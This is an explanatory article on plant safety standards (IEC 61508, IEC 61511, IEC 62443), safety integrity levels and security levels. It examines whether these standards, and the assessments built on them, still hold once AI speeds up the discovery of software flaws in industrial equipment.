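# Plant safety engineering when AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws

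## How plants are kept safe and where software comes in

Plant safety engineering means designing and running industrial plants so that breakdowns and mistakes do not cause fires, explosions or toxic releases. In chemical works, power stations and water plants, much of this now depends on software. Computers read the sensors, move the valves and shut the process down when something goes wrong. Engineers build these systems to international standards, mainly the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and IEC 62443. They justify their designs with hazard analyses and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

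Committees drafted those standards when finding flaws in industrial software was slow work for a few specialists. AI systems now do it much faster, which raises two questions. Do the standards, and the analyses and safety cases built on them, depend on attackers working at human speed? And what should plants change if AI exposes many hidden flaws at once? Both questions are easier to judge after seeing how a plant stays safe in normal operation, without an attacker.

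### A reactor with three defences

Suppose a closed steel vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat. If feed enters too fast, or the cooling water stops, the contents heat up, the reaction speeds up with them and the pressure climbs. The vessel must stay below 100 bar, roughly a hundred times atmospheric pressure. (That limit follows an example in the application guidance for IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards issued as *Functional safety* (2008). The other pressures below are round figures for illustration.)

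During normal operation, a control loop holds the vessel near 70 bar. A sensor measures the pressure. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment, compares the reading with the target and adjusts the feed valve. The loop is part of the control system, which includes all the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run the plant from day to day.

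If the pressure reaches 85 bar anyway, a safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over. It has its own pressure sensor, computer (the "logic solver") and shutoff valve in the feed line, and it closes the valve within five seconds. This specified protective action is called a safety function, and a single SIS usually carries out several. This arrangement is common. Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides on reliability calculation, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank in which the control system manages the filling and a SIS with a dedicated level sensor, logic solver and valve prevents overfilling.

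The third defence is a relief valve, which needs no sensor, signal or computer. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel reaches 95 bar, which is enough to push the valve open and vent the contents to somewhere safe.

Software runs the first two defences and is absent from the third. It is also in more places than a plant diagram shows, including "smart" pressure sensors. The first edition of IEC 61511, which the Bureau of Indian Standards printed as *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2003), distinguishes application software from embedded software. Application software is the logic written for a particular plant, such as "above 85 bar, close the valve", and utility software is the tools engineers use to write and change it. Embedded software, or firmware, is supplied by the manufacturer inside the device, and the user cannot modify it. A plant therefore cannot fix a firmware flaw alone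 and needs a new version from the manufacturer. Every other plant with the same model and firmware version has the same flaw.

The same edition of the standard requires enough separation between the control system and the SIS that the control system cannot compromise the SIS. It allows the two to exchange operating information, which most operators want so that they can see the state of the safety system on their ordinary screens. The data link is also a possible route for an intruder.

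### The vocabulary of hazard analysis

A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the hot, pressurised contents of the vessel. An initiating event is something that starts the sequence leading to an accident, such as the control system's feed valve sticking open or a cooling pump stopping. The 2003 standard defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". This deliberately broad definition covers the relief valve and the SIS, but also an emergency plan and the choice of a smaller vessel, which has less in it to release. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance puts inherently safe design ahead of add-on protection wherever practicable. For the reactor, that might mean a feed pump too weak to bring the vessel near 100 bar, though a runaway reaction could still reach that pressure.

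Independence is the hardest part of that definition to meet. In his lecture slides *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand counts a layer as independent only if engineers can show that no common cause could disable both it and another layer they have claimed.

The safe state is the condition the SIS brings the process to. For the reactor, this means the feed is closed, the cooling is on and the pressure is falling. Closing the feed valve does not achieve this at once, because the chemicals already in the vessel go on reacting. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a process may pass through several intermediate states before it reaches the safe state, and some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. If the reactor's safe state depends on an hour of cooling, the cooling controls matter as much after the shutdown as before it.

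Engineers commonly identify hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the design piece by piece and applies a fixed set of guide words to each intended condition. A wall chart from the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs lists the guide words from IEC 61882, the HAZOP standard, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". Applying "more" to pressure gives the overpressure case, and applying "no" to cooling flow gives one of its causes. The team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each deviation from the design.

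In layer of protection analysis, the analysts then take one scenario from that record and estimate how often its initiating event happens. They credit each independent layer of protection with cutting that frequency by some factor, and compare the result with the frequency they are prepared to tolerate. If the result is still too high, the SIS has to provide the remaining reduction, and the size of that reduction determines how dependable its safety function must be. IEC's *EN 61511-3:2017* (2017) includes this among several methods for setting that requirement.

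Analysts can give an ordinary control system little credit in such an analysis. The first edition of IEC 61511 let them assume that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains that the second edition changed this to 10 or less, which was already common practice. The first edition also did not let analysts assume that such a system causes dangerous demands less often than 0.00001 times per hour, or about once in eleven years. These limits are cautious because the control system may itself start the accident.

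### Worn parts and built-in faults

Everything in the reactor's protection can fail, and the standards divide the failures into two kinds according to their cause.

Random hardware failures come from wear and stress, such as when a seal degrades or a circuit burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but across thousands of similar valves, failures occur at a fairly steady rate. Manufacturers and plants can estimate that rate from their records.

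A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture or programming that is present in every copy of the product from the first day. It causes a failure only under certain conditions. The ILO Encyclopaedia's article on safety-related control systems gives "some particular combination of inputs" as the first example of such a condition. Replacing the unit does not help, because the new one has the same fault. Only a change to the design removes it. All software faults are systematic, since code does not wear out.

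How often systematic faults cause failures depends on how many remain in the product, which nobody knows, and on how often the triggering conditions occur. The standards therefore require a calculation for random hardware failures, but a disciplined way of working for systematic faults. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, which reproduces the IEC's answers to common questions, says that conventional reliability analysis of systematic behaviour is "not currently widely accepted", so engineers generally have to judge the measures against systematic failures, and software in particular, qualitatively.

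According to a note in the 2003 standard, a person can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause. The committee was presumably thinking of a test engineer reproducing a bug, but an attacker does the same thing. An attacker who knows which combination of inputs triggers the failure, and can send it, can do so immediately, even if that combination would occur by chance only once in ten thousand years.

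### What a safety integrity level promises

Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how dependable it must be. Most shutdown functions in process plants are needed no more than about once a year. For functions needed this rarely, each level corresponds to a band for the probability of failure on demand, which is the average chance that the function fails when needed. The bands and typical uses below come from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*.

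| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times | Process shutdown |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times | Process shutdown |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | Critical railway signalling |

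Process plants rarely use SIL 4, and under the 2003 standard designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, because such high performance is hard to reach and harder to maintain for decades. The grade applies to the function, so "a SIL 2 controller" is shorthand for a controller suitable for use in a SIL 2 function.

Suppose the reactor's shutoff function is a single channel with one sensor, one logic solver, one valve, and no spares. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures in the whole chain that its self-tests do not reveal. Such a failure stays hidden until the next real demand or the next proof test, in which technicians operate the function to see whether it still works. Let T be the time between proof tests.

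Just after a test the function works. At time t after it, the chance that a hidden failure has already occurred is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. This chance climbs in a straight line from zero to λT and drops back to zero at the next test. Its average over the interval is half the peak:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

With λ = 0.000001 per hour and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), the result is about 0.0044. That is between 0.001 and 0.01, so the hardware figure is within SIL 2.

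The same number also means that the function is out of action, without anyone knowing, for an average of 38 hours a year. In nearly every year the figure is zero, but in the rare year with a failure, it takes about six months on average for the test to find it. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a similar case with twice the failure rate. They find that a single component would go some 56 years before a yearly test caught a hidden failure, while a site with 25 such components should expect one about every second year.

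The result depends heavily on the test interval, T. If the plant extends T from one year to three, perhaps to match a planned shutdown, the probability rises to 0.013 and the equipment drops to SIL 1. Testing the same equipment monthly would lower the probability to 0.00037, which is in the SIL 3 range.

The formula also rests on assumptions. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of methods for this calculation, lists the usual ones as at most one demand a year and a constant failure rate. It also allows for proof tests that miss some failures, whereas λT/2 assumes that every test finds them all. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the measure suits a safety function that operates independently of the control system. These assumptions are reasonable approximations when parts fail from wear. An attacker can violate two of them at once by disabling the safety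 function and then driving up the pressure, so that the demand comes while the function is down.

The formula does not account for software faults. The failure rate λ comes from records of worn hardware, so it does not change when somebody discovers a serious flaw in the logic solver's firmware. The yearly proof test will probably not detect the flaw either. When the technicians simulate 86 bar, the valve closes and the function passes even though the flaw is still there.

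The SIL also carries requirements beyond the calculation, and these cover software. Lundteigen and Rausand divide the SIL's requirements into hardware, software and systematic integrity, and a function must satisfy all three to claim the level. For software, the developer picks suitable techniques from checklists, which include formal or semi-formal specification methods, modular design, a restricted programming language, and various kinds of testing and analysis. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that engineers cannot in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows them to claim the numerical target for the function if they have met all the requirements.

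That is a convention, and it is reasonable for accidental failures. Careful development removes faults, and those that survive tend to need unusual conditions that seldom arise by chance. But a claim of 0.0044 combines a measurement with a separate judgement about the firmware, whose remaining faults nobody has counted. That judgement also relies on the triggering conditions being rare, which does not protect against someone who can look for those conditions and create them.

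### Three standards and their division of labour

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. Its seven parts cover these systems from first concept to decommissioning. Manufacturers of safety devices apply it directly. The current second edition dates from 2010.

IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries and is written for the people who design, install, operate and maintain a SIS in a plant. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) lists chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power generation among the industries the standard covers. The IEC's February 2026 catalogue still listed the standard's 2016 edition, amended in 2017, as current. According to *Functional Safety Implementation on an Ageing Plant* (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive,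 recognises IEC 61511 as relevant good practice but accepts that a SIS older than the standards, as many in working plants are, may fall short of what it would expect today.

IEC 62443 covers the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. Derbyshire describes it as following a lifecycle too, from identifying the threats to engineering solutions and then managing security for as long as the system runs. The two safety standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, cover questions such as whether the shutoff valve closes when the pressure rises. They refer readers to IEC 62443 for most questions about attackers, such as whether an intruder can get at the computer that closes the valve.

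### From a flaw to physical harm

Reports about AI and industrial software often conflate four quite different things. The first is a flaw, such as a mistake in the firmware of the reactor's logic solver that makes it freeze when it receives a certain malformed message. If that message never arrives, the plant may run for thirty years without anyone noticing the mistake.

The flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it, which requires a way for the message to reach the logic solver. For a working attack, somebody also has to gain access to the plant's networks, deliver the message and get the intended effect on the specific model, firmware version and configuration in use.

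Even a successful attack of this kind does not raise the pressure in the vessel. The 2003 standard describes a watchdog, a device that checks whether the software is still running and can cut power to the safety outputs if it stops. If the shutoff valve closes when it loses power, freezing the logic solver stops the feed, and the company loses a day's production. The attack causes physical harm only if the logic solver freezes with the valve held open, the pressure rises during the freeze, whether through the attacker's actions or by chance, and the relief valve cannot relieve the pressure.

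That last condition depends on a decision the plant's designers made years earlier. The vessel survives even if attackers control every computer in the plant, provided the designers sized the relief valve for the worst case, with the feed fully open and the cooling lost. It may not survive if they chose a smaller valve because they could count on the SIS to cut the feed.

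## What safety standards require about attackers

Whether the designers had to consider attackers when they sized that relief valve depends largely on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable" in IEC 61508. Hazard analysis needs a limit like this because a team could keep inventing causes of overpressure indefinitely. The limit is fairly clear for ordinary users. Part 4 treats misuse as reasonably foreseeable if it may result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as an operator silencing an alarm that sounds too often. The limit is harder to apply to attackers because they have a reason to do what the analysts did not predict.

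Safety engineers traditionally looked for hazards in failures and foreseeable misuse. *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018), which applied a machinery safety standard and IEC 62443 to an industrial case, argues that they should also consider intentional misuse. They have to start doing so when they define the system, because all later risk analysis builds on that definition.

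IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 already go part of the way. In IEC documents "shall" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that a user can decline and still claim conformity. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin reproduces the main clauses in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*:

| Clause | What it covers | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.4.2.3 | Identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action | shall |
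| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.4.2.3 | If such action is reasonably foreseeable, analyse the security threats | should |
| IEC 61508-1:2010, 7.5.2.2 | If there are security threats, analyse vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements | should |
| IEC 61511-1:2016, 8.2.4 | Assess the security risks of the SIS | shall |
| IEC 61511-1:2016, 11.2.12 | Design the SIS with the necessary resilience against the identified risks | shall |

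### How far IEC 61508 goes

IEC 61508 requires a team to consider attackers in its hazard analysis, but only recommends the security steps that follow. The maker of the reactor's logic solver could record that an attack is reasonably foreseeable, decline to analyse the threats or the vulnerabilities, and still claim conformity. Part 2, on hardware, has no security clause. Part 3, on software, requires the safety manual to describe any security measures the developer has taken, but does not require the developer to take any.

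A team can also stop earlier by recording that an attack is not reasonably foreseeable. The clause gives no criterion for that judgement. Its notes refer to a definition of foreseeable misuse, but their only guidance on malevolent action is that the term covers security threats.

Hazard analysis is nevertheless a sensible place to start. Ladkin's chapter distinguishes three effects of an intrusion. An intruder can create a hazard, for example by letting too much reactant into a vessel, stop a safety function from working, or make a known hazard more frequent. If the analysts expected a high temperature once a year and an intruder causes one every day, the vessel ages faster than they assumed and the safety analysis no longer holds, even though every protective device worked each time.

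### What the third edition changes

The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508-1 closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition is not yet out. In mid-November the IEC project listing still showed it as in development, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition sets binding requirements on malicious action only for the hazard and risk analysis phase. For everything else, it refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 series of information security standards. The list of changes describes this as a clarification, which is fair, since the 2010 edition required little more. But manufacturers will now be able to cite an explicit statement that the rest is outside the standard.

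The voting draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 went further. If an assessment had identified a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk, it was "essential that measures be taken for all relevant phases" of the safety lifecycle, including the software lifecycle. IEC's current scope summary for the final text omits that sentence and extends the disclaimer from "this document", as in the draft, to the whole IEC 61508 series. The committee appears to have dropped the sentence, though it could still appear elsewhere in the published standard.

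The removal of this sentence may matter less than it seems. The sentence was in the scope clause, where IEC drafting rules do not allow requirements, and the phrase "it is essential" does not create one. An editor could have removed it for that reason alone. A page later, the same draft also excluded the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging functional safety. Even so, the sentence linked a foreseen attack to action in design, programming and operation, and nothing in the final scope text replaces it.

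### The firmer duty in IEC 61511

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 is stricter because both of its main security clauses use "shall" and apply even if the owner considers an attack unforeseeable. In the assessment required by clause 8.2.4, the owner must describe the devices covered, including anything connected to the SIS, and the threats that could exploit their vulnerabilities. The owner must also state the consequences and likelihood of an attack, any further risk reduction needed, and the measures taken. The assessment must cover design, commissioning, operation and maintenance.

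For the reactor, this means examining the logic solver, the data link to the control system and the laptop on which engineers edit the shutdown logic. Clause 8 covers hazard and risk analysis, according to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, so a security finding can lead to a requirement for more protection, as any other hazard can.

Other, more concrete clauses require access protection on the interface through which engineers change or bypass the SIS, and restrict forcing an input or output to a chosen value while the system is in service.

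Control Global's *Secure the SIS* describes how the assumed threat grew between editions, from one that was mostly physical and internal to the company to one that can come from anywhere in the world. A worked example in the second edition's guidance still reflects the older assumption, since much of its list of measures would stop only someone inside the plant. The list includes coloured labels on SIS devices, key-locked cabinets and written approval for each person who needs access, though it also includes virus checking and a ban on internet connections.

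Ladkin's chapter concludes that the clauses in both standards would not eliminate any of the weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015. Those included staff charging phones from control-room computers and unchanged factory passwords. IEC 61511 prescribes no remedy for either, so the protection it gives depends on how good the assessment under clause 8.2.4 is. A competent assessment ought to find both weaknesses, and clause 11.2.12 would then oblige the owner to deal with them.

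### The guidance behind the clauses

The notes to IEC 61511 direct readers to three documents for help with that assessment. In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, Cusimano and Gale (2018) found that the three documents total 479 pages but contain no concise instructions. One of them is ISA-TR84.00.09, a technical report on the cybersecurity of safety systems that the International Society of Automation first issued in 2013 and has since revised. Cusimano and Gale consider it helpful because it adapts general security risk assessment to control systems and SISs, but they regard it as a framework rather than a procedure.

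They propose their own procedure, modelled on the HAZOP. Assessors visit the site, record the connections they actually find and list the vulnerabilities. Operators, engineers and IT staff then hold a workshop to consider how an attacker could cause each accident already in the plant's hazard analysis. The team scores severity as it would for any accident. It has to score likelihood by consensus because "there is no database of frequencies for cyber events", and the scores only rank the scenarios against one another.

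IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), is the IEC's guidance on combining safety with security. It is a technical report, so it is not binding. Its main concept is the "security environment", which it defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security specialists establish that environment under IEC 62443, and safety engineers apply IEC 61508 inside it.

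This division of work is practical, since few people are expert in both fields. Its weak point is the assumption that the countermeasures are "effective". If someone discovers a serious flaw in the firewall that protects the reactor's SIS, the firewall may no longer be effective, even though nothing in the plant has changed. The safety engineers will not know that their assumption has failed unless somebody tells them. The report has chapters on preparing for and handling incidents, but a newly found flaw is not yet an incident.

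The same assumption can pass from one supplier to the next. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, leaves security out of the compliance tests in one of its safety specifications because it assumes the underlying mechanisms are already adequate. It instead requires a threat and risk analysis of the final application. That leaves the analysis to the plant owner, who usually knows least about the product's internals.

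German process companies can use a shorter assessment based on NA 163, a checklist published in 2017 by NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. *NAMUR NA 163 "Security Risk Assessment of SIS"* describes the checklist as setting out who should do the assessment, how often and for what scope. According to NAMUR's *NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised* (2024), the second edition also covers plants that use one controller or programming device for both ordinary automation and safety functions up to SIL 3. The assessment is meant to take no more than a day and need no special cybersecurity expertise.

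A small site is far more likely to carry out a one-day assessment than a study based on 479 pages. But a checklist can only cover weaknesses its writers knew about, and NAMUR took seven years to revise this one.

### Foreseeability in German law

Germany's Major Accidents Ordinance makes interference by unauthorised people a source of danger that operators must guard against. According to DIN's *Maßnahmen gegen Eingriffe Unbefugter*, operators must protect hazardous substances so well that serious danger from intentional interference "can be reasonably excluded". The guideline KAS-51, from the country's Commission on Process Safety, explains how. Inspectors use it, as in Bezirksregierung Köln's *Fragenkatalog „Eingriffe Unbefugter“* (2023), a regional authority's list of inspection questions. The list names NA 163 as an established checklist and IEC 62443 as one of several systematic methods.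 Its questions cover what extra measures the operators' analysis led to and how operators check that these are in place.

The history of KAS-51 shows how a judgement about foreseeability changes. According to the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, the duty had little concrete content before 2001. After the attacks of 11 September that year, operators could no longer simply treat politically motivated attacks on German industrial plants as reasonably excluded. A first guideline followed on 23 October 2002, and LANUV NRW (2021), a state environment agency, describes KAS-51 as its reworked successor. The legal test did not need amending to cover such attacks, but people began to count them as foreseeable only after an attack on another continent that had no connection to chemical works.

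A second rule, TRBS 1115-1, deals directly with cybersecurity. It was issued as Ausschuss für Betriebssicherheit's *Cybersicherheit für sicherheitsrelevante Mess-, Steuer- und Regeleinrichtungen* (2022), the work of a federal committee on the safety of work equipment, which amended it in 2025. TÜV NORD's *Einfache Zusammenfassung der TRBS 1115-1* (2024) puts it in plain language. Operators with networked safety devices must check whether malicious interference from outside could stop those devices from doing their job, and take countermeasures if so. Their first question should be whether they need the network connection at all. That is a good first question when attackers are getting faster, because a connection that does not exist is equally useless to a slow attacker and a fast one. (Ladkin's chapter warns, however, that supposedly isolated networks often turn out to have undocumented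 connections.)

Enforcement is tightening, and TÜV Rheinland, an inspection company, has announced wider cybersecurity checks at installations subject to monitoring from 1 April 2026. Industry has complained that the requirements are unclear. In a position paper, VCI (2022), the German chemical industry association, argued that KAS-51 and IEC 62443 could not be applied directly because nobody had properly aligned them with the law. It wanted regulators to explain how cybersecurity methods fit with safety methods such as SILs. The 2024 edition of NA 163 partly addresses that complaint, since NAMUR designed it so that users can assume they comply with both German rules.

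### Assumptions about speed

None of the IEC clauses in the table mentions attackers' speed, skill or number. The definitions in IEC TR 63069 list potential outside attackers, from "amateur pranksters" to hostile governments, but do not mention speed either. The phrase "malevolent or unauthorised action" covers a large group of AI agents searching firmware for flaws on someone's behalf as easily as it covers a person. These texts therefore do not state an assumption that attackers work at human speed. A more convincing claim is that people make this assumption when they carry out the duties.

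Clause 8.2.4 requires "a security risk assessment". The owner must consider operation and maintenance in it, but the clause sets no expiry date and names no event that reopens the assessment. Clause 11.2.12 then requires resilience against the "identified" risks. If the assessment was done in 2022, the design doesn't have to address a flaw found in 2026 until someone repeats it. The likelihood scores in Cusimano and Gale's workshop have the same problem, because the team bases them on known vulnerabilities and the threats at the time.

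A fixed review interval also depends on an assumption about how quickly a plant can become unsafe. BG RCI's *Cybersecurity bei üA* (2024), a presentation from the German chemical industry's accident insurer, quotes the legal aim of inspections at monitored installations, which is to ensure safe operation until the next inspection. An inspector can do this for corrosion because steel thins at a roughly known rate, but doing it for software would require knowing how soon somebody will find the next serious flaw.

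Some invented figures show how much depends on that. Suppose that flaws serious enough to change the assessment come to light at random, at an average rate of r per year, and that the owner repeats the assessment every T years. The chance that an assessment stays valid until the next one is:

chance of staying valid = e^(−rT)

With one such flaw every ten years and a review every three years, the chance that none appears between reviews is 74%. If AI raises the rate to two a year, that chance falls to about 1 in 400, and the owner would have to repeat the review every eight weeks to get back to 74%. A three-year interval that was sensible at the first rate can therefore become nearly worthless without any change by the owner.

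The definition of defence in depth, which IEC TR 63069 takes from IEC 62443, also contains an assumption about time. Its layers of protection are meant "to delay if not prevent an attack". Delay helps only if the layers hold the attacker up for longer than the plant's staff need to notice and respond. A design that allows the staff a day can fail if an attacker gets through the layers in minutes.

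The German experience after 2001 shows that people tend to judge what is foreseeable by what has already happened, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 fits the same pattern. Cusimano and Gale attribute its new clauses to governments and industry recognising that attacks could impair a SIS. The publicised incidents they list begin with the sabotage of an Iranian centrifuge plant in 2010, six years before the clauses appeared. Learning from the previous victim was tolerable when attackers needed years to prepare an attack on one plant. It works much less well if attackers can hit many plants before anyone has studied the first case.

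### Does the general duty already cover this?

Defenders of the present wording can reply that the problems described so far are poor practice, which the standards do not excuse. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 mostly set goals and let users choose how to meet them. "All reasonably foreseeable circumstances" means those foreseeable now, which include fast AI-assisted discovery of flaws. "Necessary resilience" likewise rises with the threat. IEC 61511 also requires periodic functional safety assessments during operation, to check that the plant still runs as its designers assumed. The committee behind the third edition of IEC 61508 evidently saw its text this way, since the 2025 IEC draft calls the framework "sufficiently robust and comprehensive to cater for future developments".

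Another argument for keeping security detail out of safety standards is that they are revised rarely. The second edition of IEC 61508 will have been in force for more than sixteen years when the third replaces it. A goal would stay valid for that long, but any figure for attackers' speed would soon be wrong.

Ladkin, who worked on the third edition, disputes this division of labour. When the first full draft came out, he warned a safety mailing list that many people would be unhappy because cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out" (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). He had reduced his own role in the revision in December 2019 because of how the issue was being handled. He also called IEC TR 63069 "awful" while IEC was proposing to turn it into a more authoritative technical specification with few changes.

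He blames the omission on engineers with only a superficial knowledge of the subject and on large companies manoeuvring around their liability. This is the account of one disappointed participant. His technical point is easier to assess. He estimates that 90% of the published vulnerabilities in industrial products come from software that does not strictly check the type of data it receives, a mistake that modern tools let developers avoid at manageable cost. If he is even roughly right, a binding rule against this mistake in the software part of IEC 61508 would remove many flaws before any attacker, however fast, could look for them. The third edition will contain no such rule, according to its stated scope.

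The reactor is a harder test of the goal-based defence. Suppose the owner assessed the SIS in 2022 and plans to do so again in 2027, but in autumn 2026 the manufacturer announces forty flaws in the logic solver's firmware, all found with AI in one month. Whether the owner conforms to IEC 61511 that winter depends on how broadly the standard is read. On a narrow reading the owner conforms, because the assessment exists, the design meets the risks it identified, and the next review is scheduled. On a broad reading the owner does not, because the description of threats is plainly out of date and nobody knows whether the SIS is still resilient enough. An inspector who preferred the broad reading would have trouble naming the day the breach began.

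### Naming the events that reopen an assessment

One added sentence in clause 8.2.4 would settle that case. No committee has proposed the following wording, which is only an illustration:

> The owner shall review the security risk assessment within a predetermined period after learning that a vulnerability affects a device the assessment covers, that someone has attacked similar equipment elsewhere, that the connections to the SIS have changed, or that a new method has made such vulnerabilities much easier to find or exploit.

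In IEC 61508, a similar sentence could go in clause 7.4.2.3, the only place where the third edition keeps binding security requirements, without disturbing the committee's division of labour. The idea has a precedent in a neighbouring field. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification on the security of machine control systems, has an annex on triggers for security risk assessment, including "event driven triggers". That annex is only informative, so a binding requirement would be new.

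The most practical objection is that if AI exposes hundreds of flaws, owners could spend all their time reassessing and none repairing. The word "review" allows a short screening, in which an engineer checks whether the affected device is present and reachable and then closes the file. One review can also cover forty flaws in the same product. Even so, a small water company with no security staff would find this a burden, and would need something closer to NAMUR's one-day checklist than to a full workshop.

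A list of events can also narrow the duty it was meant to clarify, because owners and their lawyers may see no reason to act on anything not listed. That would leave the plant worse off than under a broad reading of "reasonably foreseeable". The sentence should therefore state that it adds to the general duty and does not replace it.

Timing is also a problem, because the vote on IEC 61508-1 has closed and any change to IEC 61511 would have to wait for its next revision. National rules can change faster. The German committee amended TRBS 1115-1 within about three years of issuing it, and a regulator could add the same four events to its inspection questions without waiting for IEC.

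The hardest objection is that three of the four events depend on news reaching the owner, and an attacker who finds a flaw first will not announce it. Only the last event, a new method that makes flaws much easier to find, can prompt a review before anyone reports a particular flaw or attack. It is also the vaguest, so two owners could read the same announcement about an AI system and disagree on whether it counts. A regulator or national cybersecurity agency could settle this by declaring when such a method has appeared, so that every owner's time limit starts on the same day.

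## How security levels rate an attacker's skill, and what AI changes

The safety standards tell owners to consider attackers but do not describe any, and refer readers to the IEC 62443 series. That series grades protection at four security levels, each defined by the means, resources, skills and motivation of the attacker that a part of the system should withstand. The examples in the last column come from LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026).

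| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (casual or accidental violation) | None | None | None | Unintentional errors |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | Amateur hackers, disgruntled employees |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate | Hacktivists, organised crime |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High | Nation states |

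The examples of attackers at each level are only illustrative, and sources differ on them. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page of product documentation, puts cybercrime at level 2, while Wypior, in *IEC62443*, puts cybercriminals at level 3. The disgruntled employee also fits level 2 poorly. The documentation for PLCnext, a family of industrial controllers, describes level 2 attackers as lacking detailed knowledge of the plant, but an employee may know the plant better than anyone.

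The attacker's skill rises between levels 2 and 3, while attackers at levels 3 and 4 are equally skilled but differ in budget and determination. If AI makes industrial skills easier to acquire, it mainly affects the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 is a lot of work for the owner, since Wypior counts 30 further requirements at level 3.

### Zones, conduits and targets

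Owners can protect different parts of a site to different levels. They divide the site into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and conduits, which are the communication links between zones. The reactor's site might have one zone for the office network, one for the control system and one for the SIS, including the engineers' laptop. The data link between the SIS and the control system is a conduit. IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the series on risk assessment, requires owners to separate safety equipment from the rest or to treat the combined zone as safety-related.

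Each zone has a target level, which is the protection the owner has decided it needs. A product's capability level is the protection it can provide when configured properly. The achieved level is the protection the zone actually has. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* explains that the owner sets the target through a risk assessment, then buys components with that target in mind. A logic solver with a capability level of 2 can still sit in a zone that achieves only level 1 if nobody changed the factory password.

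An owner can also set a different level for each type of defence in a zone. IEC (2019) groups the defences into seven foundational requirements: identification and authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and resource availability. An owner could set the SIS zone at level 3 for restricted data flow but level 1 for data confidentiality, because reading the vessel's pressure does not change it.

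To choose a target security level under IEC 62443-3-2, the owner first estimates the worst that could happen if an attack succeeded, then divides the system into zones and conduits. Any zone whose risk is higher than the owner tolerates gets a detailed assessment. The assessors list the threats, the capability or skill of each threat's source, the vulnerabilities, the consequences and the likelihood. The standard does not prescribe how to turn these findings into a level from 1 to 4. Some owners base the level on the gap between their current risk and the risk they tolerate. Others choose the level whose description matches the attacker they expect.

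Both methods depend on the assessors' view of who might attack. In this invented example, the reactor's owner scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them and tolerates a result of 5. A burst vessel scores 5 for severity. In 2022 the assessors give an attack on the SIS a likelihood of 2, because few people understand the logic solver. The result is 10, twice what the owner tolerates. A company rule sets the target security level equal to that ratio, so the target is level 2. If the assessors met again now and raised the likelihood to 3, the target would rise to level 3, although nothing in the plant had changed.

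### The case that level 2 is out of date

The argument that AI has undermined these targets goes roughly as follows:

1. Level 2 defences should withstand attackers with generic skills.
2. Attackers with skills specific to industrial control belong to level 3.
3. AI cheaply supplies some of those skills to people who lack them.
4. A zone with a level 2 target may therefore face attackers of the kind that level 3 describes.

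The statements about levels 2 and 3 leave out a problem with the standard's definitions, in which the four attributes rise together. This mostly held for human attackers, because anyone who could write an attack for a logic solver had usually spent years learning how with someone else's funding. An attacker with an AI system might combine sophisticated means with a few hundred dollars, generic skills and little motivation. It is unclear from the definitions whether this attacker belongs to level 2 or level 3.

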